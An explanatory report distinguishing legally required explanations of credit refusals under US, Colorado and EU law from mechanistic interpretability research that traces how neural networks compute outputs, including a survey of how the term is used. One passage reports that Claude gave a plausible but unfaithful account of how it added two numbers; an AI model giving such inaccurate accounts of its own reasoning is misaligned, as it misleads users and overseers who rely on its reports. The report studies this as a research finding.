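# Two aims of AI interpretability: explaining a model's decision and tracing how it generated its output

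## Two questions about a model's output

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how and why models behave as they do. To build a modern model, engineers design a training process and supply the data, and the process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so even its makers may be unable to say how it works. Some researchers want to know why a model reached a particular decision. Others want to know what happened inside the model that made it produce one output rather than another. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to the other.

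When a person applies for a loan, the bank may run the application through a scoring model, a statistical tool that predicts how likely the applicant is to repay. The US Code of Federal Regulations, CFR (2014), describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. If the score is too low and the bank rejects the application, the applicant may ask why. A useful reply gives reasons the applicant recognises, such as a high level of debt or a short credit history. The applicant can then tell the bank if it has the wrong debt on file. Such a reply is a decision explanation, an account of why a model reached a particular decision, in terms its recipient can understand and use.

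The other case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The answer was not in dispute, but the researchers wanted to know what computation had produced it. The model might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data, or it might have identified the state first and then its capital. The researchers found internal activity representing Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they suppressed this activity and switched on the activity representing California, which they had identified with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

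Tracing means working out which internal computations caused a model to produce a particular output. The swap is good evidence that the Texas step helped cause the answer, because changing the step changed the answer in the way one would predict. But it doesn't show that the step was the only cause, and Lindsey and colleagues also saw signs of a shortcut operating alongside it. By their own estimate, their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

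Writers don't agree on what to call these two kinds of work. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model recommended accepting a credit application and "interpretability" for how it reached that recommendation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, draw the same distinction, as does the white paper *Transparent AI* (2025). But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two terms. Practitioners lean towards Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' usage but don't all agree on it. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants tied explainability to a model's output or decision, and 10 tied interpretability to its inner workings. "Mechanistic interpretability" first referred to tracing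 how a model generated its output, but people now use the term much more broadly.

### From input to outcome

A scoring model starts from input variables, which are items of data such as income, debt or years in the current job. In the simplest design it multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is the value of one input variable, each $w$ is a weight learned in training, and $b$ is a constant. The result is a credit score, which may be a number or a category under the US housing-finance rules in eCFR's *§ 1254.2 Definitions*. The lender refuses applicants whose scores fall below a cutoff.

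In this design, each product $w_ix_i$ is the amount that one variable added to the score, so anyone with the formula can see where a low score came from. A neural network has no such breakdown because it combines the variables in non-linear ways, and the effect of income may depend on debt and on everything else in the file. With either model, the refusal results from both the score and the cutoff, and studying the model won't explain why the lender chose that cutoff.

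Claude and ChatGPT are built on a kind of neural network called a transformer, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The list at each position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. All the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the prompt, whereas the network's weights stay the same after training.

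Every layer has two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons process information within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An attention head at the last word of the Dallas prompt computes a weight for each token so far, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Several heads do this in parallel. The multilayer perceptron takes the list of numbers at one position, expands it into a longer list, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result.

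Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step at layer $\ell$ like this, leaving aside some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their outputs. Because each component adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus every contribution up to that point. This matters for tracing because a researcher can isolate one head's contribution, remove or replace it, and observe the effect on the model's output. Deliberately changing an activation like this is called an intervention, and the Texas swap was an example.

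After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token it could produce next. Exponentiating every logit and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities. Software then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick often involves a random draw, which is why, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the same prompt can produce different text on different occasions. Tracing can account for the logits but not the draw, which happens outside the network, much as the lender's cutoff lies outside the scoring model. If the draw lands on an unlikely token, tracing can explain why that token had a small probability, but not why it was drawn, since that was chance.

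### Who asks, and what the answer is for

The applicant is usually a layperson with a stake in one outcome. The person who wants a trace is usually a researcher or engineer with access to the network's internals and time to experiment on them. Other people fall between these two. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors need more technical detail than policyholders do, so even a decision explanation has several audiences.

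Applicants and engineers differ more sharply in what they do with the answer. An applicant can use it to correct an error, contest the refusal or change something before applying again. The Singapore principles that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe ask financial firms to give people channels for inquiries, appeals and reviews of AI-driven decisions, and people can't easily appeal a decision without knowing the reason for it. Engineers want to use the answer to predict what a model will do in untested situations, or to repair the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. A correct trace does not automatically meet this standard. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers who have found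 a mechanism and confirmed its causal role may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

The two aims also differ in what they explain. A decision explanation usually relates the outcome to the input, such as a loan refusal to the applicant's income and debt. One common method is input attribution, which divides the output among the input variables or tokens according to their influence. Barez and colleagues point out that it identifies which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. For the Dallas prompt, input attribution could identify "Dallas" and "capital" but not Texas, which is not in the input. A trace can identify Texas, but a trace of a loan refusal might run through hundreds of internal components without showing the applicant what to do next.

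Tracing also takes more computation than attributing an output to its inputs. According to Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, attribution generally takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while tracing may require training additional networks or testing components one after another. For a bank with many refusals to explain, this difference alone is a reason to use attribution.

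Decision explanations and traces also differ in vocabulary. A decision explanation has to use concepts, which are categories that people use and can name. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a customer that the bank would have approved the mortgage if average debt had been 15% lower. A trace starts from attention heads, layers and activations. Researchers often translate these into features, which are patterns inside a network that stand for something, such as Texas. The term can be confusing because, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, traditional machine learning uses "feature" for an attribute of the input data. Calling an attribute such as income an "input variable" avoids the confusion.

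Naming features brings the two vocabularies closer, but researchers choose the names. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by looking at examples of text that activated them, and they call their brief labels very rough. Some features may have no good label. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use units of information that match no category people have a word for. A trace would be wrong if it left out such a unit, but a decision explanation cannot include one because its recipient would have no use for it.

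### One case or the whole model, finished or readable from the start

A local explanation covers one output for one input, while a global explanation covers a model's behaviour in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate local explanations with individual customers and global ones with developers, validators and regulators.

Both decision explanations and traces can be local, covering one output, or global, covering many. The review by Sharkey and colleagues comes close to treating explanations as local and traces as global. It links one strand of research to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability to the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" The Dallas trace, however, concerns a single prompt. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search for circuits, which are sets of connected internal components that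 together carry out one task. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a general capability and test it on a whole dataset of queries, while others follow the computation for one query. Decision explanations can also be global, as when a supervisor asks which input variables matter most to credit scores across all applicants.

A separate choice is whether to explain a finished model, which is called post hoc explanation, or to build one that people can read. The standard example of a readable model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of if-then rules that a person can follow from top to bottom. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so someone could read each rule in a tree with hundreds of branches but still not grasp the whole tree.

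Designing a model to be easier to read can serve either aim. Barez and colleagues contrast concept bottleneck models, which force the computation through a list of concepts that people chose in advance, with deliberately sparse networks, which have fewer connections to follow. A concept bottleneck suits someone who wants reasons in familiar words, while sparsity helps someone find out what the network learned, including things nobody thought to list. Concept bottleneck models can lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. Sparse networks can lose accuracy too, although Barez and colleagues say that larger models can recover it.

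### Both questions about one output

Both decision explanation and tracing can be applied to scoring models and language models. Cirillo and colleagues traced how a classifier, a network that sorts sound recordings into categories, produced its label. It had correctly labelled one recording as rain and another as a vacuum cleaner. They ran the rain recording again, but replaced the output of the first layer's multilayer perceptron with the output from the vacuum-cleaner run. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the label changed. Making the same swap in only the second or only the third layer also changed the label. This shows where information that distinguishes the two sounds affects the output, but less about what those layers do with it. A user of the classifier could ask a simpler question about the same label, such as which part of the recording was responsible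 for it.

Both questions can also apply to a refused loan if the bank's scoring model is a neural network. The applicant needs to know that their debt led to the refusal. An engineer at the bank might suspect that the network is inferring applicants' ages from other data, look inside it for a feature that represents age, and test whether changing that feature changes the score.

People can also ask a language model to explain its own output, but its explanation may not match what it computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows this with a sum. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Inside the network, the researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. Claude's account was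 plausible, meaning convincing to a person, but not faithful, meaning true to what the model computed. The plausible account is more useful to a child learning to add. But a plausible, unfaithful explanation could harm a refused loan applicant, who would try to fix something that had nothing to do with the refusal.

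## What the label "mechanistic interpretability" covers

People usually call studies like the one of Claude's addition "mechanistic interpretability", but they also use the name for many studies that don't trace how a model generated its output. The name is only a few years old, and most of the confusion about it comes from how it spread.

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah has since confirmed more than once that he meant the term to distinguish this work from saliency maps. A saliency map is a kind of input attribution for images that highlights the pixels to which a network's answer is most sensitive. At the time, machine learning researchers worked mostly on image classification, and those studying interpretability mostly used saliency maps. But researchers were losing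 confidence in the maps, some of which hardly depended on what the network had learned.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead studied the network's parts, proposing that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth serious investigation. Many of their examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One family of its neurons responds to curves, and each neuron responds most strongly to a different angle. When the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They could also read from the weights how simpler line and curve detectors fed into these neurons. As a check, they set the weights of a substitute circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

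For a photograph of a car, a saliency map might highlight the wheels and windows. Olah's group found neurons that respond to wheels and to windows, and the weights that connect these to a car neuron. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed in *Visualizing Weights* that the car neuron broadly responds to windows above wheels.

Voss and colleagues also compared understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that people mostly can't. Anyone who has only the instructions must work backwards. The network's weights correspond to the instructions, and its neurons correspond roughly to the program's variables, which the researcher has to name. Olah calls this "quite a deep analogy" in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*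 and extends it by comparing the network's architecture to the virtual machine on which the program runs. Later in 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, Nelson Elhage and colleagues based the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability on the same comparison, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a neural network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code, so there may be no readable version to recover. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the hope that one exists the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They don't argue that it is true, though they think the whole project depends on it.

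### From images to language

In slides on the term's history, Wiegreffe (2024) says the switch from image networks to language models came in December 2021, when Anthropic began its own series of articles on transformers. Studying circuits instead of saliency maps had been a real change for image researchers, but it was a much smaller one for language researchers.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of the insides of language networks since at least 2016. They had a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They occasionally used saliency maps, but more often they studied attention patterns, altered neurons to see what changed, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. The contrast with saliency maps that had motivated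 Olah's term therefore hardly applied to their work.

Many of the people who now took up mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They came because of arguments that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong. Some people in the wider AI alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared that the findings would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know about this work, and the newcomers were often unfamiliar with the NLP literature.

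Researchers have given different origins for activation patching. In this technique, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another and observes the output, as Cirillo and colleagues did with the rain and vacuum-cleaner recordings. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their tools, and Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suggested that "mechanistic" mainly described an author's social network.

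Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published on the NLP side since 2019, and much of their evidence for the quarrel comes from social media posts, so they write as well-informed participants. They still credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and they accept that some of the newcomers' work went beyond what NLP had done, such as explaining how pairs of attention heads work together. Barez and many colleagues, including Saphra, describe the same years more mildly in a 2026 survey, as a period when scattered communities converged under one term.

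NLP researchers then began to use the label too. Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation is that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and interest and money had gathered around "mechanistic" work. It is less clear how widely the label has spread. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe that academia has not broadly adopted it. In the Web of Science database, they found 23 publications from 2024 that matched "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". But they note that the database leaves out the blogs and forums where much of the work appeared, so the figure of 23 is surely too low.

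### Four senses of one label

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current senses of the label, two technical and two cultural. The differences show up when we apply each sense to the same four pieces of work: a saliency map for an image classifier, a probe, an activation-patching experiment, and SHAP applied to a credit model. SHAP, a widely used input attribution method, would estimate how far each input variable, such as debt, moved a refused applicant's score.

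In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is how a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Activation patching qualifies because the researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect. Saliency maps and SHAP fall outside this definition. Deleting the pixels that a saliency map highlights is a causal experiment, but it tests the input and doesn't explain the steps in between. A probe does examine the network's internals, but it shows only that some information is present in the activations, and the network may never use that information.

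Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which would require tracing the complete causal path from input to output. The account of "ABABA" would then fail, since it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the early work that made the term famous.

The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, so the probe now qualifies. A saliency map still doesn't, because it is only about pixels, even though software computes it by passing gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes) back through every layer. Barez and colleagues point out that the same calculation can score internal activations, and in that form it would qualify. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow to the broad technical sense may have been inevitable. The reverse-engineering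 definition never specified which methods were acceptable, and nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts.

In the narrow cultural sense, the label covers whatever the newer community produces. It therefore includes an activation-patching study by a member of that community but excludes the same experiment from the NLP side. Saphra and Wiegreffe found this sense in a popular 2022 guide by Nanda, which said mechanistic work "feels distinct", partly because of its culture and research taste. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not give that label to the 2022 paper credited with the method, which had used it to edit a model. The community has also adopted gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that includes saliency maps, although Olah had wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from that family.

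Finally, the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. All four examples fit, including a paper that applies SHAP to a credit model. (A bank that runs SHAP every day as a matter of routine isn't doing research, so its work would fall outside all four senses.)

| Example | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
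| Saliency map for an image classifier | No | No | Depends who did it | Yes |
| Probe | Only if an intervention follows | Yes | Depends who did it | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Depends who did it | Yes |
| SHAP on a credit model | No | No | Depends who did it | Yes |

Only the two technical senses distinguish one method from another. The cultural senses are nearly useless for finding out what a study has established.

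### A branch, the whole field or a sibling

Writers also disagree about how mechanistic interpretability relates to other research on explaining AI. Some treat it as a branch of explainable AI, some use the term for all of interpretability, and others treat it as a separate category alongside the methods usually used to explain a model's decisions.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka take the first view, treating explainable AI as every effort to uncover how AI systems reason and behave, and mechanistic interpretability as one research programme within it. This is hard to reconcile with their other usage, in which explainability concerns "why" and interpretability concerns "how". They use "explainable AI" both for the entire field and for the part of it that explains decisions after the fact. They contrast that part with "interpretable AI", meaning models that are transparent by design, such as decision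 trees. Mechanistic work fits neither description well, because researchers study how a model works, but they do so in finished models that nobody designed to be readable.

The second arrangement is Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad cultural sense, in which "mechanistic interpretability" means the same thing as "interpretability". Many people use the term this way, but doing so leaves no word for the narrower kind of research.

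Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, adopt the third. They list mechanistic work, which uncovers causal mechanisms, alongside approaches that measure the influence of individual inputs and approaches that look for high-level concepts governing behaviour. Barez and colleagues arrange the field similarly, with interpretability as the parent category and behavioural testing as a further subcategory. This arrangement has the advantage of putting SHAP and activation patching under different names. But the subcategories overlap, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. A concept-based study becomes mechanistic once the researcher intervenes on the concept and observes the effect.

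Part of the disagreement disappears for authors who treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, because it then hardly matters which word names the parent field. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the two words interchangeably, while noting that others reserve them for separate research agendas. They instead divide explanations of opaque models by audience. Some are for non-specialists, and others are for theorists, who need to test hypotheses and refine them over many experiments. They place mechanistic interpretability in the second group and say that it doesn't directly target end users or the general public.

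That is close to the difference between the loan applicant and the engineer, but audience is an unreliable basis for classifying research. An engineer might run the same experiment on a credit network for a journal article or to answer a customer's complaint. The audience affects how the engineer should report the result, but not whether the experiment found a cause.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had earlier divided the field differently from all three arrangements. In a 2018 article, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, he separated transparency, as in a small decision tree, from post hoc explanation of a finished model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class mechanistic interpretability as post hoc, since the researcher starts with a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a third category. In their view, researchers using post hoc methods look for accounts that correlate with a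 model's behaviour, which may be just-so stories, whereas mechanistic researchers try to recover structure already inside the network.

The two papers mean different things by "post hoc". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use it to refer to when an explanation is produced, and in that sense the Dallas trace is plainly post hoc. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to refer to what an explanation has to match. Their contrast is useful but a little unfair to methods like SHAP. A SHAP value can be a bad estimate of how inputs influence an output, but it can't be a false account of the network's internal steps, because it doesn't describe them.

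### Two recent definitions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that an explanation of a network must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. It has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. It leaves out the rest of the system, such as the random draw that picks each token and any tools or documents the network can use. This is a serious restriction if a lender builds a language model into a larger system, because the whole system makes the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and suggest that a separate field may have to study whole systems.

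An explanation is "ontic" if the things it names really exist, as far as anyone can tell. If someone says that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the explanation has causes and steps, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. For a network, this condition rules out explanations built on features that the researcher has imagined.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them and lengthens the rod. Saying that all metals expand when heated only cites a law, without giving these steps. The last condition, falsifiability, means that some possible observation would show the explanation to be wrong.

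Barez and colleagues set a less demanding standard. Their first criterion is that the work must engage with a model's internals, such as its neurons, attention heads or learned parameters. The second is that it must make causal claims. Researchers establish these by intervening, for instance by removing a component, patching an activation or steering the model (pushing its activations in a chosen direction while it runs). A probe alone fails the second criterion, but it can become part of mechanistic work if the researcher changes the activations along the direction the probe found and checks the effect.

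Both definitions exclude SHAP, saliency maps, and probes used on their own, but they differ on partial explanations. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activations and shows that pushing along it reliably makes the model's answers more polite. The experiment involves the model's internals and supports a causal claim, so it meets Barez and colleagues' criteria, but it doesn't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's because it doesn't describe the steps by which the direction changes the words. Even the Dallas trace may not meet theirs if "without gaps" is taken literally, because Lindsey and colleagues saw signs of a shortcut alongside the Texas step.

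Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what a finished mechanistic explanation should look like, whereas Barez and colleagues describe what kind of research belongs to the field. The second description is a more practical boundary, since hardly any current work would meet a strict reading of the first. It also includes some quite weak results. Barez and colleagues themselves say that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim to have identified the mechanism behind it.

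Barez and colleagues also don't keep strictly to their two criteria. Later in the survey they define mechanistic interpretability as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, without mentioning interventions. This is the broad technical sense again, and a probe could meet it. Since even a survey that sets out to make the terminology more precise shifts between definitions, it is unsurprising that other authors do too.

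### The case for a wide label, and its cost

There are good reasons to use the label broadly. It brings together people who study the same models with much the same tools. It can also correct accounts of the field that omit relevant work. Williams and colleagues deliberately include earlier and parallel work from NLP and computer vision, which the narrow cultural sense leaves out, and Barez and colleagues count research from as far back as 1986 as part of the field's history. Descriptive methods also often supply the targets for interventions, so a single project may begin with a probe and end with a causal test, and a strict label would cover only half of it.

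As a result, readers can no longer tell from the label what a study has shown. Suppose a lender tells its regulator that it has a mechanistic interpretation of its scoring network. If the lender means this in the narrow technical sense, it has found causes inside the network. If it means the broad technical sense, it may only have trained a probe, and if it means the broad cultural sense, it may have run SHAP and never looked inside. A regulator who assumed the narrow technical sense when the lender meant the broad cultural one would badly overestimate what the lender knew.

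A loose label also makes the research harder to find. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the literature, they missed relevant papers that didn't contain the word "mechanistic" and turned up irrelevant ones from biology and physics, where mechanistic explanations are common.

From here on, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" to mean research that makes causal claims about a network's internals, and notes any wider use. This definition is close to Barez and colleagues' two criteria. "Interpretability" still refers to the whole field. Excluding a probe or a SHAP analysis from the narrower term is not a criticism of it, and a SHAP analysis may be exactly what a bank needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that their own, stricter boundary implies no criticism of the work it excludes.

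Explaining a decision and tracing how a model generated its output are different aims, but one experiment can serve both. For example, an engineer who suspects that a bank's network infers applicants' ages might change the activity that represents age and find that the credit score changes. This experiment is mechanistic interpretability whether the engineer is repairing the network or answering an applicant who complained of discrimination.

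## What a refused credit applicant must be told

The engineer's experiment might show that age affects the score, but the bank still has to answer the applicant who complained. Laws in the United States and the European Union limit how much the bank can leave out of that answer.

### Specific reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. The lender can send this statement with the refusal or tell applicants how to ask for it.

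The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Although the low score did cause the refusal, that reply would tell the applicant almost nothing.

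The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to give "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived there long enough. The bureau also considers it unlikely that giving more than four reasons would help the applicant.

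The commentary offers two ways to choose the reasons when a scoring system awards points for each factor. Both compare the applicant's points with an average:

$$g_i = \bar{p}_i - p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points the applicant earned on factor $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average for a comparison group. The factors with the largest gaps $g_i$ become the reasons. The comparison group can be the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can be all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170:

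| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 55 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Credit history | 35 | 50 | 15 | 65 | 30 |
| Income | 60 | 55 | −5 | 70 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 45 | 42 | −3 | 45 | 0 |

When the applicant is compared with people who just passed, the main reason for refusal is debt. When they are compared with the second group, it is credit history, and the lender might also list income, even though this applicant earned more points for income than people who just passed. A letter based on either comparison would be lawful, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to reapply, because it shows where they fell short of people the lender approved. Neither calculation works directly on a neural network, because the network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender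 would need an approximation such as SHAP.

The reasons also have to explain the lender's decision, which may involve more than a score. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer rejects it, the reasons have to come from the officer's review. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used in a refusal, usually with up to four key factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB's commentary, this list doesn't satisfy ECOA. The list explains why the score was low, but the lender may have refused for some other reason.

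### What the bureau said about complex algorithms

*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a CFPB policy circular, states that ECOA and Regulation B don't permit lenders to make credit decisions with algorithms so complex that the lender can't accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. It adds that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote says that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

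Under a second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), lenders couldn't just tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample letter. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, the bureau thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believed that profession was broadly related to future income. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

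The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau shouldn't enforce or rely on the guidance during its review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*.

The withdrawal has limited practical effect because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal duties of their own. It changed neither ECOA nor Regulation B, so lenders must still state the principal reasons for a refusal specifically and accurately. It did remove the bureau's explicit position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty, along with its examples of reasons that are too vague. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is close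 enough to "profession", but the commentary still requires an accurate description of the factors the lender scored.

### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers lending, and other areas such as jobs, housing and insurance, whenever an automated system materially influences the outcome.

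Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request further information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can have inaccurate data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores, so an applicant can make the lender correct a wrong debt figure but not a score.

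The statute requires that a human reviewer have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", but it doesn't expressly promise the applicant the principal reasons for the decision. The applicant may therefore not learn which factors mattered. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the state's draft rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argued that people can't use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds of the decision. For loans, ECOA partly addresses this problem, since lenders must still give applicants the federal statement of reasons. A lender can use that notice for both laws if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

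Some details are unsettled because the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules on these disclosures. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply, and asked for at least twelve months. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date in *A view from DC*.

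### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

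CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from disclosing anything more, and lost in 2019. The judges noted that the agency had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which wasn't enough for her to understand her score.

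That decision was final, but CK still got nothing, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK challenged the City's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

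There was good reason to check the assessment that led to the refusal. It had found that CK couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month, but the information the agency had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR entitled her to know.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step in the automated decision. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex.

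The judges based this standard on what the information is for. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can give their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

The explanation must also be faithful, because the words "actually applied" rule out a simple account of some other calculation. In CK's case, the Court said that if the "equal weighting" gave a different result from the actual profiling, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. This goes further than US law, under which a lender can name a factor without saying in which direction it counted.

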